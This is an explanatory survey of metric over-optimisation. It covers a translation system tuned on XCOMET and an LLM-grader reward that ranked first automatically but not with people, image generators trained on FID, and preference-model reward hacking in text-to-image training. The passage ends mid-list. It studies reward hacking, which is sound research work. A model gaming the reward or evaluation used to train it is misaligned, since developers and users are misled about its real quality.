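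Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, ranked first in automatic evaluation for 30 of 31 language pairs. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) highlights this result in its abstract. People then judged 16 of the pairs, 14 with ESA and two with MQM. Even counting statistical ties, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in only two, English to Italian and English to Korean. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16.

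| From English to | AutoRank: Shy | AutoRank: Gemini | ESA: Shy | ESA: Gemini | Shy's rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 | 2–4 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |

Did training on metrics cause the gap? Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how they built the system. After supervised training, they applied reinforcement learning with the reward

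$$r = 0.2 \cdot \text{BLEU} + 0.4 \cdot \text{XCOMET} + 0.4 \cdot \text{DeepSeek}$$

where the last term is a grade from the language model DeepSeek-V3, and a KL penalty held the model near its starting point. They then generated five candidate translations of each text and trained a second model, with the same reward, to pick one or combine them. So the system optimised a close relative of one AutoRank metric directly, and a grading method much like two others.

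The scores for English to Czech fit this account. XCOMET-XL gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.639 and Gemini 0.574, and the other two trained metrics also scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher. GPT-4.1 graded Gemini higher, 91.5 to 89.4, and Command A graded the two almost equally. People preferred Gemini. Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead therefore came from XCOMET and the metrics most like it.

Still, Kocmi and colleagues say only that the discrepancy "may be due to" the training signal, and the caution is justified. Zheng and colleagues report no human comparison with a version trained without the metric reward, so we can't tell how much of the gap the reward produced. Other causes contributed in some languages. Many systems asked for Egyptian Arabic produced Modern Standard Arabic, which annotators penalised heavily. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 3.2 out of 100 for Egyptian Arabic, while GPT-4.1 scored 77.0. CometKiwi can't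 detect this fault because its input doesn't specify which language the output should be in.

The gap also doesn't mean that the reward made the translations worse. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best *constrained* system, a category for open models with at most 20 billion parameters, and ranked first in that category in 10 language pairs. Cohere's models allow a rough before-and-after comparison. People judged both the ordinary Command A and CommandA-WMT, a version with preference tuning, MBR decoding and step-by-step reasoning, in eight language pairs. AutoRank improved in all eight, and the human score improved in six, for example from 76.4 to 82.6 for English to Czech. The human score fell slightly for Czech to German and from 74.0 to 34.6 for Egyptian Arabic. Several things changed between the two versions, but the pattern resembles something much worse than regressional Goodhart in Egyptian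 Arabic, and regressional Goodhart in most other languages, with real gains that the metrics exaggerate.

The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would judge. They could afford to evaluate about 18 per language pair and reserved eight of those places for the best-scoring constrained systems, so a system tuned to the metrics could take the place of a better one. For the following year, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system.

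In 2026, three metrics learned from human ratings agreed with human judgments less than the overlap metric chrF did. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a later Tencent report, reproduces the conference's comparison, which averages agreement on individual passages and on whole systems. chrF scored 0.746, COMET 0.736, XCOMET-XXL 0.681 and CometKiwi 0.575. The best official entry, the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash used as a grader, scored 0.830. Widespread optimisation against the COMET family would produce this pattern, but other causes could too. These COMET models date from 2022 and 2023, and the WMT25 organisers had already noted that researchers usually establish such metrics' reliability on single sentences, not paragraphs.

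### A metric without a reference is itself a translator

Better ratings would not remove every weakness of quality estimation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, point out that any metric $M(x, y)$ that needs no reference also defines a generator:

$$g_M(x) = \arg\max_y M(x, y)$$

For each source text, this generator outputs whatever translation the metric scores highest. Evaluating a translator with $M$ therefore amounts to using one generation model to judge another. As a result, developers can search for $g_M(x)$ at test time, as QE decoding does with its 128 samples. Systems that resemble $g_M$ also get higher scores than equally good systems that don't, and no human translation can outscore $g_M$'s own output, however poor that output is. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that such metrics are useful for diagnosing a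 system's faults but shouldn't be used to measure progress on a task where the aim is the highest possible score.

A good reference limits this circularity by adding information that the metric doesn't have, but not all references are good. At WMT25, the professional references were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. Kocmi and colleagues therefore combined metrics that use references with metrics that don't, since the two kinds tend to fail in different places.

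The argument also applies beyond translation, because the reward models that developers use to train chatbots are also learned from human judgments and also work without a reference. Gehrmann lists faults that metric researchers and reward-model researchers discovered separately, including spurious correlations and reward hacking, and shows that specialised metrics can beat reward models on particular tasks. Reward-model researchers could borrow these metrics and also WMT's practice of having people rate a fresh set of systems each year, including systems that have optimised the previous year's metrics. Through these ratings, the WMT organisers found that the system AutoRank ranked first was not the one people rated highest.

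## Can an image generator be trained on FID, and do people prefer the result?

Researchers can now train an image generator directly on FID, and it can reach a much lower (better) score than real photographs. In the largest test of this kind of training that used human votes, people preferred the trained generators to the originals, but the training combined FID with two similar distances. The evidence on training with FID alone comes from other metrics and from researchers looking at samples. It suggests that the images improve at first but the score later becomes misleading.

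FID scores a set of images, whereas most translation metrics and the preference reward models that developers use for images score single outputs. A generator can therefore improve its FID by changing the mix of images it makes, even if no single image gets better.

### How FID is calculated

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID as an improvement on an earlier metric, the Inception Score. Both metrics rely on Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The Inception Score is high when the network assigns each generated image to a class with high confidence and the classes vary from image to image. The calculation doesn't use real images. A generator that made only one recognisable picture per class could score close to the maximum of about 1,000.

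To calculate FID, a program passes a large set of generated images, usually 50,000, through Inception-V3. It ignores the predicted classes and records the 2,048 numbers, or *features*, that the network computes just before them. It then calculates the mean of the features, $\mu_g$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma_g$, which describes how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Real images give $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ in the same way. FID is the Fréchet distance between two bell-shaped distributions with these means and covariances:

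$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first term compares the averages and the second compares the variation. Lower is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature measures how strongly the network detects a beak, and that it has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images. A generator with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 1. Another has exactly the right mean but makes pictures that are all much alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it scores 2.25. So FID also penalises a lack of variety.

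Heusel and colleagues checked that FID rises as images get worse. It went up steadily as they added more noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to real images, and also when they mixed unrelated pictures into a set of faces.

### What FID does not measure

FID compares only means and covariances. In the beak example, half the real images might be birds, with a value of 5, and half other things, with a value of 1, which gives the mean of 3 and the standard deviation of 2. A generator whose values follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would score a perfect 0, even though many of its pictures would have a value near 3, which no real image has.

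FID also doesn't detect copying. The earlier program that returns stored training images would have an almost perfect FID, because researchers usually compute the score against the training set.

The choice of features matters most. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) found that FID for portraits was most sensitive to areas outside the face, where the network detected things like seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. ImageNet has classes for these objects but none for people or faces. A face generator therefore has to produce such objects in the right proportions to get a very low FID.

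Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then lowered FID without changing any images. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which a generator is trained to produce images that a discriminator mistakes for real ones. They gave each face a weight and adjusted the weights to minimise FID. When they drew 50,000 faces with probabilities given by the weights, FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78. The same distance computed with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions and not trained on ImageNet, fell by only 4.3%. Both the highest-weighted and the lowest-weighted faces included good and visibly flawed pictures in roughly equal proportions. The researchers judged this by inspecting the pictures themselves, without a rating study, but a real improvement as large as the fall in FID should have been obvious.

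Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also found a case where this had probably happened by accident. Projected FastGAN, a GAN whose discriminator used a network trained on ImageNet, matched StyleGAN2's FID on faces, but participants in a preference study by Sauer and others judged its faces lower in quality and less varied. Its faces also scored worse on the CLIP-based distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run or comparing settings of the same model, but they are wary of using it to compare models that differ a lot in design or training.

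Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested FID against human judgment on a much larger scale. They collected 207,000 answers from over 1,000 paid participants, who saw one image at a time and judged whether it was real or generated. The generated images came from 41 sets, each made by a different model, across four datasets. They measured the *human error rate*, the share of images that people got wrong, so a more realistic generator has a higher rate.

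Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between this error rate and FID, or any other common metric that uses Inception features, except on CIFAR-10, the dataset of tiny images. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and tied with GANs on the fourth, a set of faces, but FID often ranked them below GANs. The distance agreed much better with people's judgments when Inception was replaced with DINOv2, a network trained on a large set of unlabeled images.

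This test measures only realism, while FID also measures variety. A generator that produced the same perfect picture every time would pass the test. Stein and colleagues therefore measured variety separately, and found that it didn't explain the disagreement between FID and human judgment. For instance, a GAN called GigaGAN had a better FID than most of the diffusion models on ImageNet, even though its variety was further from that of real images.

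### Adding FID to a GAN's loss

Backpropagation can run through FID, but in 2020 it was too slow to be practical. FID requires the square root of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, which took about ten seconds to compute at each training step. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, showed that for a batch of 128 images a much smaller matrix gives the same answer. This cut the time per step from about 12 seconds to 0.23, saving around 13 days over 100,000 steps.

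When researchers added FID to the usual loss of three GANs, validation FID improved in all of them. For SNGAN trained on CIFAR-10, it fell from 21.81 to 11.48, a better score than those of two newer GANs with improved designs.

To find out whether the pictures also improved, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj took a trained generator called BigGAN, removed its discriminator and trained it further on FID alone. A bird without a beak gained something like a beak, and a headless dog gained a head. Both changes appeared every time they repeated the experiment, but some of the dogs ended up with two heads.

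The FID formula helps explain this. If generated dogs have too few heads on average, the term for the means pushes up the "head" features by the same amount in every picture, even if the dog already has a head. The covariance term adds some guidance, for example that eyes and heads should occur together, but neither term specifies how many heads one animal should have.

In other experiments, FID training caused what the researchers call "unrealistic" artefacts in Glow, a generator that has no discriminator, and in SNGAN after they removed its discriminator early in training. The researchers suggest that a discriminator normally learns to spot and penalise such artefacts. If so, it does a similar job to the likelihood term that kept Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-trained summaries readable. All these judgments are the researchers' own, and they collected no ratings.

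### Estimating over 50,000 images while learning from 1,024

A batch of 128 images is too small to estimate FID well. The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a small batch makes the generator seem to lack variety in most directions. A rough estimate can still reflect a weak generator's biggest faults, which may be why it helped those older GANs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (the 2026 paper that introduced *FD-loss*) reports that training a stronger generator on the distance computed from each batch alone made FID worse, from 3.31 to 3.84, even with batches of 1,024 images.

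FD-loss separates the images used to estimate the distance from those used to calculate the gradient. One version works like this:

1. The computer keeps the features of the 50,000 most recently generated images in a queue.
2. At each step, the generator makes 1,024 new images. Their features join the queue and the oldest ones leave it.
3. The program computes the distance between the whole queue and the stored statistics of the real images.
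4. Backpropagation runs only through the 1,024 new images and treats all the others as fixed numbers.

A queue of features from earlier images keeps the FID estimate stable, while the compute needed for each step depends on the batch size. With the queue, FID fell from 3.31 to 0.89. But a queue can be too long, because its oldest features come from an outdated version of the generator. With 500,000 images in the queue, FID was 1.22. A second version stores no features and instead keeps running averages of their statistics, with more weight on recent images. It lowered FID to 0.81, and the paper uses this version for its main results.

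This stage of training uses no real images directly, only a mean and a covariance matrix computed from them beforehand.

### The lowest FID did not mean the best score elsewhere

Nothing in FD-loss requires Inception features. The researchers also trained the same generator, a small model called pMF-B that makes a picture in a single step, on distances computed with other networks. To compare the results, they needed a score that didn't depend on one network. For a network $\phi$, they divide the generated images' distance from the training set by that of real validation images, which are photographs kept out of training:

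$$\text{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\text{FD}_\phi(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\text{FD}_\phi(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}$$

A score of 2 means the generated images are twice as far from the training set as new real photographs are. FDr6 is the average score over six networks: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP and CLIP. MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP and CLIP were trained to match images with text.

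| Features used for training pMF-B | FID | FDr with CLIP | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| *Real validation images* | *1.68* | *1.00* | *1.00* |

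Training on Inception features gave an FID of 0.81, less than half the 1.68 of real photographs. This lower score does not mean the generated images were more realistic than photographs. Measured by FDr6, they were still more than ten times as far from the training set as real images were.

Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID, to 7.71, but gave a much better FDr6 than training on Inception features did (5.85 versus 13.70). That comparison favors the SigLIP-trained model, because SigLIP is one of the six networks in FDr6, and the SigLIP distance accounted for more than half of the improvement. The CLIP distance is better evidence because none of these models was trained on it. By that measure, the SigLIP-trained model was about twice as close to real images as the Inception-trained one. However, CLIP and SigLIP both learned from images paired with text, so they may miss some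 of the same flaws.

The Inception-trained model still improved on the original. Its distance fell for all six networks, not only Inception, and the researchers thought its pictures looked better. They also thought models trained on the newer networks produced objects with better structure, despite their worse FID.

The researchers then pushed Inception-based scores as far as they could, with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. The resulting model had an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real validation images, and an FID of 2.09. It beat the original pMF-B on both metrics, but its pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. Its FDr6 was 50.66, nearly four times worse than before training. A developer who checked only Inception Score and FID, two common metrics, would have thought the model had improved.

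### What people voted on

The FD-loss researchers also ran a human preference study, with 2,929 valid votes from 17 people. Each voter saw two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or a tie. The voters didn't know which model had made which grid. Three of the six pairings compared a trained generator with its original version, both starting from the same random noise. The other three compared a generator with real photographs.

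For all three generators, people preferred the version trained on FID to the original. One of the originals, JiT, takes 50 steps to make a picture, while its FID-trained version takes one. People still preferred real photographs to the best generator's pictures.

All the trained models in the study had learned from the SigLIP, Inception and MAE distances together, so the votes support training on a combination that includes FID. They also show that people can see gains of this kind. Nobody voted on a model trained on Inception features alone, so the claim that the model with the lowest FID looks worse than models trained on newer networks is based on sample pictures and other metrics. With only 17 voters, a few people's tastes could affect the size of the preference, but its direction was the same for all three generators.

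The generated pictures' loss to real photographs is consistent with the distances measured by networks not used in training. For the largest pMF model, the average FDr over the three networks used in training was 1.09, so by those measures its pictures were almost as close to the training set as real ones. The average over the three held-out networks was 2.69.

A Fréchet distance also measures closeness to a particular set of images, which may not be the kind users want. The same researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates pictures from written prompts, with two reference sets. Its pictures tended to look like photographs when the reference was 3 million web photographs, and more like illustrations when it was 60,000 stylised images made by GPT-4o. People who wanted a photograph would presumably prefer the first version, regardless of its distance from the second set.

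### When the distance keeps falling and the pictures get worse

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the failure of such training *Fréchet hacking*. To demonstrate it, they froze the generator pMF-B and searched for one fixed pattern of noise that would lower FID as much as possible when added to every picture. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the noise was clearly visible. Since the pattern is the same for every picture, it can't repair the faults of any particular one, so the whole gain comes from errors in the metric.

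The same thing can happen gradually during ordinary training. Gao and colleagues trained the smallest JiT model on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception distance improved by 29.4%, while its CLIP distance, which was not used in training, got 8.5% worse.

The FD-loss results show a similar problem. Training on Inception alone cut the FID of all three sizes of JiT to below 0.8, but left their FDr6 worse than the originals'. For the smallest, FDr6 rose from 15.65 to 22.48. This comparison is a little unfair, because the training also turned a 50-step generator into a one-step generator. When the medium-sized JiT made pictures in one step without extra training, its FDr6 was about 215, and Inception training reduced that to about 13. That was still worse than the 50-step original, whereas training on all three distances beat the original on both FID and FDr6.

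In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training the smallest JiT for longer on the three distances worsened its FID from 1.00 to 1.71 and its FDr6 from 5.53 to 7.70. This doesn't quite fit over-optimisation, because FID was one of the training targets. The training may have become less stable.

### Making the metric adapt to the generator

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues add a feature network that starts as a copy of Inception and changes during training. Training alternates between two steps. First, the generator learns to reduce the distance between its images and real ones, as measured by three fixed networks and the changing one. Then the generator stays fixed while the changing network adjusts its features to increase the distance between real and generated images. If the generator has found a pattern that the current features miss, the changing network can learn to detect it, so the generator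 shouldn't be able to exploit that pattern for long.

The network could also increase the Fréchet distance without finding any new difference between the images. Multiplying every feature by 10, for example, makes the distance 100 times larger. To prevent this, the method first rescales the features so that, across the real images, each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and no two are correlated. In the beak example, a generator with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has a raw distance of 2, which becomes 200 if the feature is multiplied by 10. After rescaling, the distance is 0.5 in both cases. Without rescaling, training broke down and FID rose to 10.69.

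For the smallest JiT, the full method reduced FID from 1.00 to 0.79 and the average FDr over three held-out networks (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP) from 8.45 to 6.03. The average FDr fell by a larger proportion for the medium-sized JiT, from 5.46 to 3.20, but only from 2.69 to 2.50 for the largest pMF. The scores got worse when Gao and colleagues added the extra network but kept it frozen, so the benefit came from letting the network change, not from adding it.

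This resembles a GAN, but an ordinary discriminator didn't work as well. Adding a discriminator to FD-loss lowered the smallest JiT's FID to 0.90 but slightly worsened the held-out average, to 8.90. This is some evidence against Mathiasen and Hvilshøj's idea that a discriminator is enough to stop training from lowering FID without improving the images, although they used different generators and discriminators.

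Gao and colleagues judge their method by automatic metrics and sample pictures, so it's still uncertain how much of the improvement people would notice. The results on held-out networks make the improvement more credible than a lower FID alone would, but these networks are a fair check only while developers don't select for them. FDr6 is already losing some of its independence, because *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) trains generators on the same three distances and compares its training settings using FDr6, half of which consists of those distances.

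## What happens when image generators are trained to please a preference model?

A preference model scores images to predict which of two images people would choose for the same prompt. Training a generator on that score often improves its pictures at first. If training continues, the score keeps rising while the pictures turn garish, gain unrequested elements, or lose requested ones. One generator won clearly more human votes after such training, but its reward combined a preference model with several checks on what the picture contained.

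### How the scores work

CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, turns each image and each text into a list of numbers. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between the list for the image $x$ and the list for the prompt $p$, apart from a scaling factor and a floor at zero:

$$\cos(f(x), g(p)) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(p)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(p)\|}$$

No human ratings go into this score, so an ugly picture of the right objects can score well.

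PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) also start from CLIP, but their developers trained it further on people's choices between images, as Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another image-and-text network, and lets image and text features interact before it produces a score. HPSv3, the newest version of HPS, replaces CLIP with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input.

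To fit a score $r$ to pairwise choices, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. It gives the probability that people choose image $x_1$ over image $x_2$ as

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid p) = \frac{e^{r(x_1, p)}}{e^{r(x_1, p)} + e^{r(x_2, p)}} = \sigma\big(r(x_1, p) - r(x_2, p)\big)$$

The preference model is trained to maximise the probability of the choices people made, using the same loss that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. Its predictions depend only on the difference between scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt would change no prediction. An image that scores 5 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than an image that scores 3 on another.

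Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, compared how often these models predict people's choices correctly on several test sets:

| Scoring model | ImageReward test set | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| Aesthetic score | 57.4% | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
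| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

On HPDv3's pictures from newer generators, CLIP predicts which picture people prefer no better than chance, and the older preference models are right at most two-thirds of the time. HPSv3 does better, but its training data came from the same collection. None of these tests uses pictures from a generator optimised for the score being tested.

### Following the gradient or comparing samples

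A preference model is a neural network, so a developer can backpropagate its score into the generator. The gradient specifies how to change the image to raise the score fastest. One common method, ReFL, sends the gradient through only the last denoising step or steps, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*.

Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from 2025, needs only the scores. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, and the program compares each image's score with the group's:

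$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

If four images score 7, 8, 9 and 12, their values of $A$ are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training makes the last image more probable and the first two less probable. The group's mean serves as the baseline in REINFORCE.

A flow-matching generator normally turns the same starting noise into the same picture every time, so it makes no random choices whose probabilities training could adjust. Flow-GRPO creates such choices by adding some fresh noise at each sampling step. It also uses a KL penalty to keep the generator close to the model it started from.

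Backpropagation may make a reward easier to exploit than reinforcement learning does. Hong and colleagues credit this hypothesis to earlier work by Zhang, Tzeng and others, who reasoned that backpropagation has direct access to the reward's gradient. Following the gradient can lead to changes that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, like the fixed noise pattern that lowered FID. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the generator already produces occasionally, which may slow exploitation but doesn't prevent it.

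### Four rewards, the same broken pictures

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, a generator that builds pictures token by token, on four different rewards. The rewards were HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a vision-language model tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. They tracked eight automatic metrics over about 3,000 training steps.

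Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for matching the prompt. Training on the detector or on ORM did the reverse. The HPS run's metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated. PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards, not even HPS, although PickScore and HPS are both fit to people's choices.

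A fall in one automatic metric doesn't prove that people would like the pictures less. But under all four rewards, the trained generators also made mistakes anyone could see, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out whether the rewards could detect such mistakes, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, and human annotators had marked one as clean and the other as flawed. In the last column, a tie counts as half:

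| Scoring model | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, 53% is indistinguishable from guessing, and 42% is probably worse. The same version of HPS predicts 83% of people's choices on HPDv2, so its usual validation figure doesn't reveal this weakness. The detector and ORM mostly gave both images in a pair the same score, as would be expected if a mangled racket is still counted as one.

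ArtifactReward, in the last row, is the researchers' proposed fix. They asked an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, and used the probability of "no" as the score. Rather than retrain the model, they used a program that repeatedly rewrote the question to better separate flawed images from clean ones, using about 200 labelled examples. The final wording lists things to look for, such as blending errors and odd lighting, and excludes deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward leads the table partly because the other scoring models were not built for this task.

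Adding ArtifactReward to the other rewards raised the overall score on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades the pictures, in every combination tested. These are some of the results for the two sizes of Janus-Pro:

| Reward | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Overall, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
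| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.380 | 0.661 | 0.488 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.379 | 0.570 | 0.516 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.523 |

GPT-4o and ArtifactReward are both vision-language models, so they may miss the same flaws. A second benchmark also used models as judges. Human ratings might show a smaller gain.

The table also suggests that HPS is not always a bad target. According to GPT-4o, training on HPS alone improved the smaller generator overall, including in realism, but made the larger one slightly worse. Something similar may have happened in translation, where selecting by a single metric seems to have helped older systems more than newer ones.

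### Saturated colours, extra people and changes of style

The direction of the drift depends on the preference model. Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO twice, once on HPSv3 and once on their own model, DiT-Reward. They fitted DiT-Reward to the same mixture of human preference data but built it from the image generator's network instead of a vision-language model.

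In both runs, faces and objects eventually became stiff and front-facing, and invented details accumulated. The HPSv3 run also increased saturation and contrast, sometimes producing implausible colours. The DiT-Reward run kept shapes more intact, but its images had muted colours and unrequested faces, and followed the prompt less closely. The preference data were the same, so the raters' tastes can't explain this difference.

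During the DiT-Reward run, the reward on test prompts rose from −0.94 to 5.06. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded the images every 60 steps, and their grades peaked while the reward was still rising. GPT-5's grades averaged 7.18 out of 10 across checkpoints for the generator trained on HPSv3 and 7.41 for the one trained on DiT-Reward, compared with 7.29 for the original generator. Gemini's average grades were higher for both trained generators than for the original.

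Liu and colleagues also built a preference model out of an image generator. In long training runs, the generator being trained added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and it moved towards anime or illustration when the prompt didn't specify a style. They noticed that their reward model tended to give higher scores to pictures with people in them. PickScore, which they had held out, rose along with the reward early in training but later stalled or fell.

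Ban and colleagues found nearly the opposite change of style. In 205 failures of a generator trained partly on Arena votes, the two common faults were cinematic photorealism in pictures that were supposed to be drawings and garbled text that the prompt hadn't asked for. So there is no single "reward-hacked look" that a developer could screen for in advance.

Most of these observations come from researchers looking at samples, but Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, did ask people. They trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 by backpropagation through the last two denoising steps, using CLIP, HPS and two newer preference models, ICT and HP. Training on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised the CLIP score by 7.3% but lowered HPS by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%.

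Their own method sets a separate target for each prompt, because some prompts allow higher scores than others. It generates 50 images per prompt and keeps those that no other image beats on every reward. Training then moves the generator's scores towards those of the kept images. A GPT-4o-based agent also drops any reward that has started to produce damaged images.

Ten annotators compared the results on 300 prompts for appeal and fidelity to the prompt. They preferred the new method to the original generator 76% of the time, to training on HPS alone 74% of the time, and to training on HP alone 61% of the time. The annotators didn't compare the HPS-trained generator with the original directly, but a rough estimate from the Bradley–Terry formula is that it would beat the original in about 53% of comparisons, and the HP-trained one would in about 67%. On a different set of prompts, HPS training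 had raised the HPS score in 88% of cases, and HP training had raised the HP score in 90%. If the estimates are right, people saw much more improvement from HP training, even though each kind of training raised its own score about equally often.

Combining all four rewards in a weighted sum wasn't a reliable fix. The annotators preferred the new method 80% of the time, which suggests that the weighted sum was no better than the original generator.

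### Do the pictures leave the space of real images?

In August 2026, Han, Liao and colleagues proposed a common cause in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. Most grids of pixels look like static. Realistic images occupy only a thin region among them, which mathematicians model as a curved surface, or *manifold*. Ideally, preference training would move probability along this surface towards the images people like. But training changes the path from noise to image, and the reward alone doesn't keep the end of that path on the surface.

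They prove that if a training step moves an image even slightly at right angles to the surface, a small enough step of that kind takes the image off it. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. Han and colleagues think it is likely in FlowDPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images without a separate reward model. In simplified form, its loss is

$$\text{error on the preferred image} - \text{error on the rejected image}$$

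The first term trains the generator towards a real image. The second falls whenever the generator gets worse at reproducing the rejected image, whatever it produces instead.

Their toy experiment replaces images with points on a curved surface in three dimensions. The surface has two bumps, which count as preferred, and a dip between them, which counts as rejected. After training, they generated 10,000 points with each method:

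| Method | In the preferred regions | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, held loosely to the original model | 92.0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, held tightly to the original model | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| Ordinary training on preferred points only | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| ThermoDPO, the proposed method | 92.7% | 92.2% |

When FlowDPO was only loosely constrained, it generated points that satisfied the preference almost perfectly but were all invalid. ThermoDPO avoids this by adding a penalty for failing to reproduce the preferred example. Ordinary training on the preferred points did nearly as well as ThermoDPO, and with ten times as many steps it did better than the ThermoDPO result shown here.

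For real images, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a reward for spelling the requested text correctly, not a preference model. FlowDPO raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered the HPSv3 preference score from 8.68 to 6.83. ThermoDPO raised both, to 0.87 and 9.46. In a human evaluation on 30 prompts, the only annotator, one of the paper's authors, generally preferred ThermoDPO's visual quality. This evaluation is too limited to show what people in general would prefer.

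The account fits duplicated limbs and melted objects well, but it fits the other drifts less well because an unrequested person or an anime portrait can be an ordinary image. Han and colleagues themselves expect the effect to be harder to notice with rewards like PickScore, which respond to overall image quality.

### Combining votes with checklists

Ban and colleagues built the reward behind the 69-point Elo gain mentioned at the start. They began with a preference model fitted to about 5 million Arena votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. Training FLUX.2-dev on that model alone kept raising the reward, but quality soon levelled off and then declined. The pictures increasingly lacked things specified in the prompt. They attribute this to the single score, in which better looks can make up for missing content.

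They added three other terms:

- **Faithfulness.** A language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 18 on average, and a vision-language model answers them for each picture. The reward is the share answered "yes". If the prompt asks for tiny skulls and there are no skulls, the question about their size automatically counts as "no".
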